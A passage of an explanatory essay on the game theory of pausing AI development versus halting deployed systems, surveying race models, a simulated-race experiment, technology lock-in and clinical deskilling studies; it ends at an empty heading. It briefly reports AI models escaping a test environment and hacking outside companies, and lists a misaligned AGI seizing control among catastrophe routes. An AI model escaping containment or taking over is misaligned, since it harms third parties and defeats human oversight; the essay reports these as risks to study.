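# Halting a running AI system compared with pausing AI development: how dependence changes the payoffs

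## Pausing training, switching off a running system, and the games that describe them

An AI developer can show restraint in two ways. It can pause, which means delaying or suspending the training of a new system while its released systems stay in service. Or it can halt a system, which means switching off one that people are using. Both acts could lower a danger that rival developers share, and in both cases the developer has to consider what its rival will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to compare the two.

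In August 2026, OpenAI announced a pause in training that took no product away from its users. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had suspended one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Work on customer-facing products continued, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

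Two months earlier, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had to switch off models that were already on sale. At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, it received a US government order barring foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it concluded that it could comply only by disabling them for everybody. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that access ended late the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure counts people who had access, not people who depended on it. Anthropic's other models kept running, and the company was acting under orders, so the episode doesn't show what it would have chosen. It does show how the timing of the loss differs, since Anthropic's customers lost models they had been using that morning, whereas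 OpenAI gave up some improvement it would have had later.

### Training, inference and deployment

Engineers train a model by starting with a very large set of adjustable numbers, feeding in text and other data, and running an algorithm that changes the numbers little by little until the model performs well. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm shifts the numbers towards whatever scored highly. A large training run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and it produces what is in effect a file of these numbers.

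Inference means running that file to do work. Each question a user types into a chatbot triggers new inference, which uses chips at that moment. Deployment means making inference available to users, through an app or through a connection that other companies build into their own software. A pause doesn't affect the finished file, the chips that run it or customers' access to it. A halt cuts off users' access to inference, but the file survives and the developer can switch the model back on.

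Training and inference are harder to separate inside the laboratories. Reinforcement learning includes inference, since the model has to attempt a task before anyone can score it. OpenAI also stopped some inference in its research clusters that summer, for runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. But outside customers were not waiting on the output of those runs. The harm from a halt comes from dependence, the extent to which users would lose something they cannot quickly replace if a system stopped.

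### The rivals and their four payoffs

The rivals may be two companies or two states. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to build tools for "coordinating this sort of pacing across labs and across countries" (quoted in Forlini). The countries are mainly the United States and China.

They share the risk that a powerful system does serious harm that its makers did not intend and cannot contain. A small example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and four other services. A competitor that had stopped all its own work that month would have been no safer from those models.

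Suppose that two rivals, A and B, each choose once between stopping and continuing, without seeing the other's choice. "Stopping" can stand for a pause or for a halt. Four outcomes are possible, and game theorists label A's payoff in each with a letter:

- R (reward): both stop.
- T (temptation): A continues and B stops.
- S (sucker's payoff): A stops and B continues.
- P (punishment): both continue.

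To decide whether to stop, A should compare R with T if it expects B to stop, and S with P if it expects B to continue. A joint stop is worth having for A only if it prefers R to P. A side's ranking of the four outcomes determines which game it is in. The first three rows below follow the usual orderings in political science, which Oye (1985) sets out with their stories in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. His definition of deadlock requires only that at least one side prefer continuing together to stopping together (P > R). Several rankings fit that definition, and several fit harmony, so the last two rows each give one typical ordering.

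| Game | A's ranking, best to worst | If B stops, A should | If B continues, A should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | continue | continue |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | stop | continue |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | continue | stop |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | continue | continue |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | stop | stop |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. If all the hunters hold their places around a stag, they will eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the rest go hungry. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve but would rather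 swerve than crash.

In a deadlock, both rivals continue, and neither would prefer that both stop. In harmony, each side stops out of self-interest, whatever its rival does. Oye defines harmony slightly differently, as any case in which a side would rather stop alone than continue alone (S > T). A side that ranks the outcomes R > P > S > T meets his definition but not the first one, because it would continue if it expected its rival to.

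### Stable and unstable outcomes

Numbers make the two central games easier to compare. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. Here is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by stopping. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B, so they end at 2 each although both would prefer 3 each. That outcome is an equilibrium, which W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains as an outcome where each side is making its best response to the other and so has no reason to change. Mutual stopping is not stable, because either side can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by continuing.

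And here is an assurance game:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that the 3 and the 4 have swapped places. Each side now prefers stopping together to continuing alone, which creates a second equilibrium. If both stop, neither gains by restarting, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 3. If both continue, neither gains by stopping alone, because its payoff would fall from 2 to 1. The rivals can therefore get stuck continuing even though both would prefer to stop together.

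How sure of B does A have to be? Treat the payoffs as real amounts and not just ranks, and let p be the probability, in A's estimate, that B stops. Stopping is the better bet when

p > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is one half. Suppose instead that stopping alone is disastrous, so that S is −7 rather than 1. The game is still an assurance game because the ranking of the payoffs hasn't changed, but A must now be more than 90% confident that the other side will stop too before stopping makes sense.

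Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, makes the same point using the hunters. A man who will starve if he does not eat that day is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Oye holds that in a game played once, only the order of the payoffs matters in theory. That is right for the prisoner's dilemma, where continuing is the better choice at every value of p, but in an assurance game with any doubt about what the other player will do, the size of the payoffs also matters, as Jervis's example shows.

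Jervis's hunter may doubt even a companion who means well. He may fear that the companion has not understood the situation, will be unable to resist chasing a rabbit, or distrusts another member of the party. Voicing this fear makes things worse, because it gives the others reason to worry about him. States have the added difficulty that leaders who sincerely want to keep a bargain cannot bind their successors.

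Assurance is harder to get when there are more players. The term goes back to an economics paper on how much a society should save, *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen, 1967), which distinguished two problems. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) restates them for any number of players. In the "isolation paradox", a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. In the "assurance problem", cooperating is the best choice if everyone else cooperates, but not otherwise. Under that strict condition, if one of five AI companies refused to stop, the other four would have reason enough to continue. The condition may be looser in practice, because four of the five companies stopping might still remove a good part of the danger.

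### Why the label matters for policy

Rivals in an assurance game need a way to see what each other is doing. Each already wants to stop if the other does, so an agreement would not need to punish anyone. Jervis argues that inspection helps in this situation because it relieves immediate fears and warns of later dangers. He also recommends splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that a side that is cheated loses little. For AI, that might mean a two-week pause that both sides can check before they attempt a six-month one.

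In a prisoner's dilemma that is played once, inspection achieves nothing unless something also changes the payoffs. Even with perfect proof that A has stopped, B gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by stopping. Suppose an outside authority imposes a fine worth 2 on any side that continues while its rival has stopped. T drops from 4 to 2, below R, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. If the authority fines everyone who continues, whatever the rival does, P also drops, from 2 to 0, and stopping becomes the best choice in every case. A government could collect such a fine from two companies, but it isn't clear that anyone could collect one from the United States or China.

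Oye describes some substitutes. A government can reduce its own gain from cheating, for instance by publicising an agreement so that a breach would embarrass it, though some such moves also leave it more exposed if the other side cheats. Repetition can also help, since a side that expects to meet its rival again has future cooperation to lose. But this works only if each side can detect the other's breaches and if the payoffs stay much the same from round to round, a condition that Oye calls "quite restrictive". It looks especially restrictive for AI, where the payoffs may change if one side continues development alone for a year.

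In a deadlock, there is no agreement that both sides would prefer to the conflict. Oye's example is a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer an arms race to arms control. He adopts the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that an observer who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a bargain they both wanted. One unwilling side is enough to cause a deadlock. If Beijing preferred a joint stop to a race and Washington did not, better inspection would not produce an agreement. Someone would first have to change Washington's mind about the danger of the race or the value of winning it.

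In chicken, by contrast, someone will want to stop, and the two sides compete over who it will be. Jervis notes that the game can shift to chicken once both sides see mutual continuation as the worst outcome, and that each then has a motive to look immovable so that the other gives way. By the rankings in the table, this change in view turns a prisoner's dilemma into chicken, but it turns an assurance game into harmony. Greater fear of the shared danger therefore does not always make a joint stop easier to reach.

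Rivals who mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma will not look for an agreement that would have held, and rivals who make the opposite mistake will sign one that fails. Jervis cites as an example a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson worked through what would follow if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, and he found that the balance favoured building. He never considered the case in which neither built. When R, the payoff for mutual restraint, is left out, only T, S and P remain to be compared, and in both tables above that comparison favours continuing.

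In the 1980s, political scientists took up the question of which game describes a given cooperation problem. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. He contrasted it with coordination games, where the difficulty is settling on a common course, rather than with the assurance game, but his lesson that different problems call for different institutions applies there too. Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, likewise tied the usefulness of multilateral organisations to the type of problem that states face. Reviewing this literature, Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, observed that its writers thought cooperation was harder in situations like the prisoner's dilemma and implied that such situations were more common and more fundamental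 in world politics.

Researchers disagree about whether a race to build AI is an assurance game, in which each side would stop if the other did, and most of the dispute concerns pauses in development. Halting a running system adds a difficulty because a side that depends on the system loses its use. This loss lowers the side's payoff from stopping, whether the other side also stops (R) or continues (S). It doesn't change the payoff from continuing, whether the other side stops (T) or also continues (P). A large enough loss could therefore push R below T and turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side would stop. The central question is whether dependence on a running system makes the loss that large.

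## Whether pausing development is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

Dependence can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma only if the rivals start in an assurance game. Researchers disagree about whether they do, even when they study the same rivals, usually the United States and China. Most of their models describe a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work, or to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task.

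### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast of the next decade of AI reportedly influenced US policy circles, thinks that a country a few months behind could stay behind permanently. He argues that this would make any arms control agreement unstable, because each side could break out of it quickly and would gain a great deal by doing so. Another commentator, Hunter Ash, argues that a country can build nuclear weapons and has a reason not to use them, because its rival could retaliate, but that a country that secretly built an AGI it could control, and switched it on, would win before its rival could respond. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes and answers both writers.

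In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against the same view, which they break down into four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough to dominate everyone else), that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing for it or probably will. They illustrate the resulting prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone.

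*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation paper, models the argument as a game between two countries. Each chooses once between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which reduces safety. Exactly one of them will build it. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, while a country that accelerates alone improves its odds. The winner gets a larger payoff than the loser. If either country accelerates, both also suffer a shared loss, representing catastrophes such as losing control of the system.

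Suppose that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2, and that a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of winning. Accelerating against a restrained rival then raises its chance by 25 percentage points. Since the two prizes differ by 8, that is worth 2. The type of game depends on whether the shared cost is smaller or larger than this:

| Outcome for one country | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
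|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline (R) | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone (T) | 7 | 5 |
| Its rival accelerates alone (S) | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 5 | 3 |

With a shared loss of 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, and both end with 5 when they could have had 6. With a shared loss of 3, they are in an assurance game. So the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, despite the report's title. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both believe that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks.

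In both columns, a country does better to accelerate if its rival does. This follows from the assumption that the danger is a weakest-link risk, meaning that one accelerating country causes the full shared harm and restraint by the other does not reduce it. The model also has no real pause, since even the cautious choice is to build AGI at the normal pace.

In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the baseline pace yields higher payoffs in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. That threat is weaker when AGI is close, because AGI may arrive before the punishment starts.

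A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. It starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play can help in the model by Abraham and colleagues, so its effect depends on the model. Conditions for cooperation could appear once Root includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.

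Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had proposed sabotage as a way to keep the peace. Under their "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states would deter aggressive bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attack. In Root's equilibrium, both sides actually carry out the sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. If that is right, Root's payoffs are also somewhat doubtful, because they make sabotage worth attempting.

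### The case for an assurance game

Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions used to justify a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that a state losing the race would then have reason to attack before it is too late, while a state winning it may lose control of what it builds. They also argue that a race would undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that the rivals face a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

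Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant the four assumptions for the sake of argument and list five routes to catastrophe:

- a misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with human values, takes over;
- whoever controls an obedient AGI misuses it;
- a country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI;
- a series of smaller shocks ends in collapse;
- people gradually hand over power to systems that each behave as intended.

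These arguments rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. The two philosophers also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. Greater risk and a smaller prize make racing alone less attractive than joint restraint. But they concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, so they are describing an assurance game.

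How much risk is enough? *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* offers a formula. Let W be the value of winning with a system that stays under control, and suppose that losing to such a system costs the same amount. Let q be the probability that the winner loses control, and D the size of the loss to everyone if that happens. If neither side builds, nothing changes, and the payoff is zero. The four payoffs are then:

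- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W − qD
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD
- P = −qD, because each side is as likely to win W as to lose it

With any risk short of certainty, R is higher than P, and P is higher than S. The only open comparison is between R and T. Joint restraint is stable if qD is larger than (1 − q)W, which means that

q > W / (W + D).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, pausing changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game at a 50% chance of doom. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more.

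The harm of losing to a rival drops out of this formula, and the author takes this as an answer to Ash. That harm still affects how much trust a side needs before it stops. Under the earlier formula for assurance games, a side should stop only if its confidence that the rival will stop exceeds (1 − q)W / qD. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side must be more than 44% confident in its rival at a 20% risk of doom, and more than 81% confident at a 12% risk. If losing is also three times as bad as winning is good, the 44% rises to 62%. Just above the switch point, then, an agreement is possible in principle but would need nearly perfect verification.

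One reader of the post objected that W may be larger than it looks, because building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The author replied that government leaders don't take life extension into account, though company heads might.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the weakest-link assumption. In their model, only the winner's caution matters, so a state that pauses alone does lower the danger, because it may still win. The model has four variables:

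- the gap in capability between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, from none to winner-takes-all;
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of a safe win;
- technological uncertainty, which makes a lead in capability less decisive.

The researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if a racing state wins. They derive this figure from surveys, but it is not itself a survey result. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of AI researchers in one large survey saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

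The results fall into four "worlds". For two equally capable states with a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty, the formulas imply that the outcome depends on the ratio of a catastrophe's harm to the value of a safe win. Below a ratio of about 1.6, both states race (Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game (Trust). Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). The fourth world, Subversion, requires unequal rivals. If the leader would win 88% of races run at the same level of caution, then at ratios between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it.

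These figures look far more favourable to a pause than the LessWrong post's, mostly because the two use different scales. At a 15% risk, the post's formula requires doom to be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, with both measured from the outcome in which both sides stop. On that scale, the 1.6 becomes 4.2. The remaining difference arises because a state that races against a paused rival wins only 82% of the time in Roussel and colleagues' model.

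Their "pause" is also milder than the word suggests. If both states pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence, but does so safely, so neither has given up its chance of winning. They argue that leaders increasingly fear a loss of control, citing expert letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This is good evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show how a head of government would weigh a catastrophe against winning.

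### Rivals who can watch and respond

In most of these models, each side chooses once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead studies two firms that can change speed at any moment and see when the other does. The paper appeared in September 2026, the same month several AI executives called for slower development.

Each firm picks a speed from zero (a pause) to one (the maximum), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a steady speed v, more slowly than a racing firm. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) either stays the same or grows as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms'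 profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

Now put both firms level with each other and exactly on the threshold. They can race, or they can "pace", which means advancing together at the speed of the threshold and running no risk. If they race, their profits grow faster, by (1 − v)(α − β), but they face the hazard. Let h be the effective hazard, a constant that sums up how much the changing hazard takes away from the value of racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that there are three regions:

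- If h is below (1 − v)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If h is between (1 − v)(α − β) and (1 − v)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − v)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and v = ½, for example, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

In the low-hazard region, each firm prefers both firms racing to both pacing, so the game is a deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. The middle region is an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races. If the rival would join it in pacing, slowing down leads to lasting safety. In the high-hazard region, a leader gains by waiting on the threshold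 for a while even if its rival never slows.

The game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma because each firm sees any breach immediately and can respond by racing too. As long as the hazard never rises above the upper boundary, firms can sustain pacing exactly when both prefer it to racing. However, the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and they would race in fewer cases if they also counted harm to society. Pacing also has to start in time, because firms already far above the threshold would rather keep racing than wait so long for safety to catch up.

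Hidden capabilities make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. AI companies often have stronger models in-house than they have released. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys the model, after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then race unseen during the lag. Its rival will also race after discovering this, but by then the cheating firm has a lead, and it keeps both the lead and the extra profits until a disaster occurs.

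In the middle region, firms therefore keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. For a constant hazard and the parameters above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the longest tolerable lag is about two thirds shorter at a hazard of 0.7 than at 0.9. If the lag is longer than the limit, both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can be trusted to do so. An outside evaluator who works inside the company and reports on its unreleased models would shorten the lag.

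However, Roussel and colleagues describe a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's progress, because they skimp on safety. Each team in that model decides once and cannot respond to what it later learns. Transparency is more likely to help if rivals can still change course.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's profits depend on how capable its systems are, not on how fast they are improving. A firm that pauses therefore keeps its current capability and profits, and gives up only growth. This is a fair description of a company that suspends a training run while its products stay on sale, but the results don't carry over to a halt that also cuts off revenue.

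The second assumption is that capability above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause. The firms cannot reduce that capability and can only wait for safety to catch up. If the main danger comes from systems that already exist, a joint pause leaves that danger in place at first and removes it slowly.

### How people behaved in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played a race for money in pairs, as rival companies. In each round, a participant chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

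The company that had gone furthest won a bonus of 100 points, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The risk of a setback rose the more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The rival's last move mattered more, since the odds of participants choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the rival had chosen it.

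Being behind made people more likely to choose Unsafe when both players had just chosen Safe. This finding gives the paper its title, but it was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The analyses of the rival's last move and of race position were also exploratory, so their results need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

Fernández Domingos and Han also calculated which game the participants were in, using a simplified nine-round race between players who always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe. Two safe players expect 59 points each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one expects 5.4. If m is the maximum risk, an unsafe player expects 121.6 × (1 − m) against a safe rival and 68 × (1 − m) against an unsafe one. Safe is the best reply to Safe when m is above about 0.515, and Unsafe is the best reply to Unsafe when m is below about 0.921. Between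 those values, the race is an assurance game. Between about 0.13 and 0.515, it is a prisoner's dilemma. Below about 0.13, it is a deadlock, because two unsafe players do better than two safe ones.

By this calculation, the 60% and 90% groups were both playing an assurance game. A player in the 60% group should choose Safe only if at least 68% confident that the rival will, while a player in the 90% group needs only 3% confidence. Yet the two groups chose Unsafe equally often, so their choices did not closely follow these thresholds.

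The switch points also depend on players never changing course. If players can copy their rival's last move, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. A rival can choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on, and win by half a step at almost no risk. This would be a reason for a real agreement to have inspection in place from the first day.

The experiment's main limitation here is that a setback hurt only the winner, so the results cannot show whether people would hold back to avoid a disaster that threatened both competitors.

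### The size of the shared risk against the winner's prize

In the one-shot models of a shared danger, whether pausing is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on what a side would do if its rival stopped. Continuing would improve that side's chance of winning but add to the expected harm from a catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the side would continue because the improved chance matters more to it than the added harm, and an assurance game if the added harm matters more and it would stop too.

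Nobody has measured either quantity. Expert estimates of the risk differ widely, and weighing doom against winning is a value judgement. For both sides to stop, they must also agree to some extent about the danger. Suppose both think doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, but Washington puts the risk at 20% and Beijing at 2%. Washington would stop if Beijing did, but Beijing would continue whatever Washington did, so Washington would continue too. This is why Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the danger as well as a way to verify what each side is doing.

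A pause can therefore be either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. It is a prisoner's dilemma for leaders who think the risk of catastrophe is small compared with the prize for winning. For leaders who put the risk at 10% or more and regard a catastrophe as at least ten times as bad as winning is good, it is an assurance game, provided they can see whether the other side has really stopped.

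## How dependence on a running system builds up and who loses when it stops

On the day a company releases an AI system, switching it off would disrupt users very little, since they managed without it the day before. A year later, switching it off can be much more disruptive, even if the system hasn't changed, because people have adjusted to having it. Those adjustments account for much of the stopping cost, which is what a side gives up by stopping, regardless of what its rival does.

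### How users come to need a system

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system to read claims. At first, the claims staff check its work. Then the company moves most of them to other jobs, takes on more customers than the old team could have handled, and stops updating its manual for processing claims by hand. It also buys software that sends the AI's decisions straight to the payments department. If the system stops now, the company can't return to the old procedure the next morning, because it no longer has the staff, an up-to-date manual or the spare capacity.

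Competition pushes firms to depend on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms which keep strict human oversight will lose ground to firms that hand more decisions to AI, possibly until they can no longer compete. It expects similar pressure on states, because a country that relied on people for defence or economic planning could fall behind one that relied on AI. Some of the loss from stopping therefore comes from a rival's continued use of AI, and would disappear if both sides stopped together. Other losses would remain, since an insurer that had relied on AI to handle claims would still be short of claims staff.

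Dependence can begin before a system arrives, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". They argue from incentives rather than measurements that if people expect AI to take over a task, firms and workers have less reason to invest in learning it. The skill then becomes scarcer, which makes the AI more necessary. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, firms would have less reason to dismantle their old procedures.

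Popularity can also make a technology harder to leave. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it, and small inducements to individual drivers won't get them to switch.

In his model, users choose one after another between technologies A and B, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Some users prefer B on its merits. If d is the size of that preference and s is the value each adopter adds, these users will choose A once its lead in adopters exceeds d / s. Suppose B is worth 4 units more to them and each adopter adds 0.01 units. Once A leads by more than 400 adopters, every new user picks A, so its lead keeps growing and B stops improving.

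Compatibility can lock railways into a track gauge. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting railways use it. An AI model is likewise worth more to a company if its suppliers' software works with that model. Arthur concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that standard taxes and subsidies could not easily undo such a lock-in. An order to halt is more forceful and could move all users at once, just as a government could make every driver switch to the other side of the road on the same night. But users of a halted system would have to fall back on an alternative that few people had been using or improving.

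### The Collingridge dilemma

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reviews the work of David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology who described the general problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". One of his examples was the car. In 1908, it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution cars would cause.

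A pause comes early, when stopping causes little disruption but the evidence of danger may be thin. By the time of a halt, people may have seen the harm for themselves, but they can no longer easily do without the system. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article about this dilemma, gives some reason to think the early stage is easier. Risk management has tended to work better, and to cause less dispute, when the risks came from scientific research rather than deployed technology. However, the article also lists diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the difficult cases, and AI fits that description at either stage.

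Developers can partly avoid the dilemma by testing models before release. For example, the July 2026 break-out of OpenAI's models revealed a danger during testing, before customers depended on them.

Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in electricity supply. Planners forecast demand generously and expanded supply to match, because they feared a shortage more than a surplus. Consumers then adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand rose as forecast. The same could happen with AI if companies build data centres for the demand they expect and then sell the capacity cheaply enough to create that demand.

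He thought that features such as long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and reliance on specialised infrastructure made a technology hard to change. Large AI data centres have most of these features. But if the owner of a data centre switches off one model, it can run another, so these features make AI in general harder to give up than any one system.

### Whether skills fade

Colonoscopy provides one measurement of fading skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen. After that, the doctors had the AI's help on some days and not on others.

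The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months or so before AI was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

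Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI support may become less focused without it. But the study was observational, and the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many examinations in the later period. Detection rates also fell most at the centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if chance had inflated some early figures.

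In the later period, doctors who had the AI's help found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference was not statistically significant. Something other than fading skill may therefore have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The doctors in that study still used AI on other days, whereas a halt would take it away altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing complete removal. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures below are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least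 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly between the beginning and the end. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may wear off after the AI is removed. Their result is also inconclusive, because some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase and all of them were gaining experience throughout.

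Together, the studies give only weak evidence that a few months with AI would leave experienced doctors unable to cope without it. A halt many years from now could be much harder, because it would also affect doctors who had never learned to work without AI.

### Known losers and unknown beneficiaries

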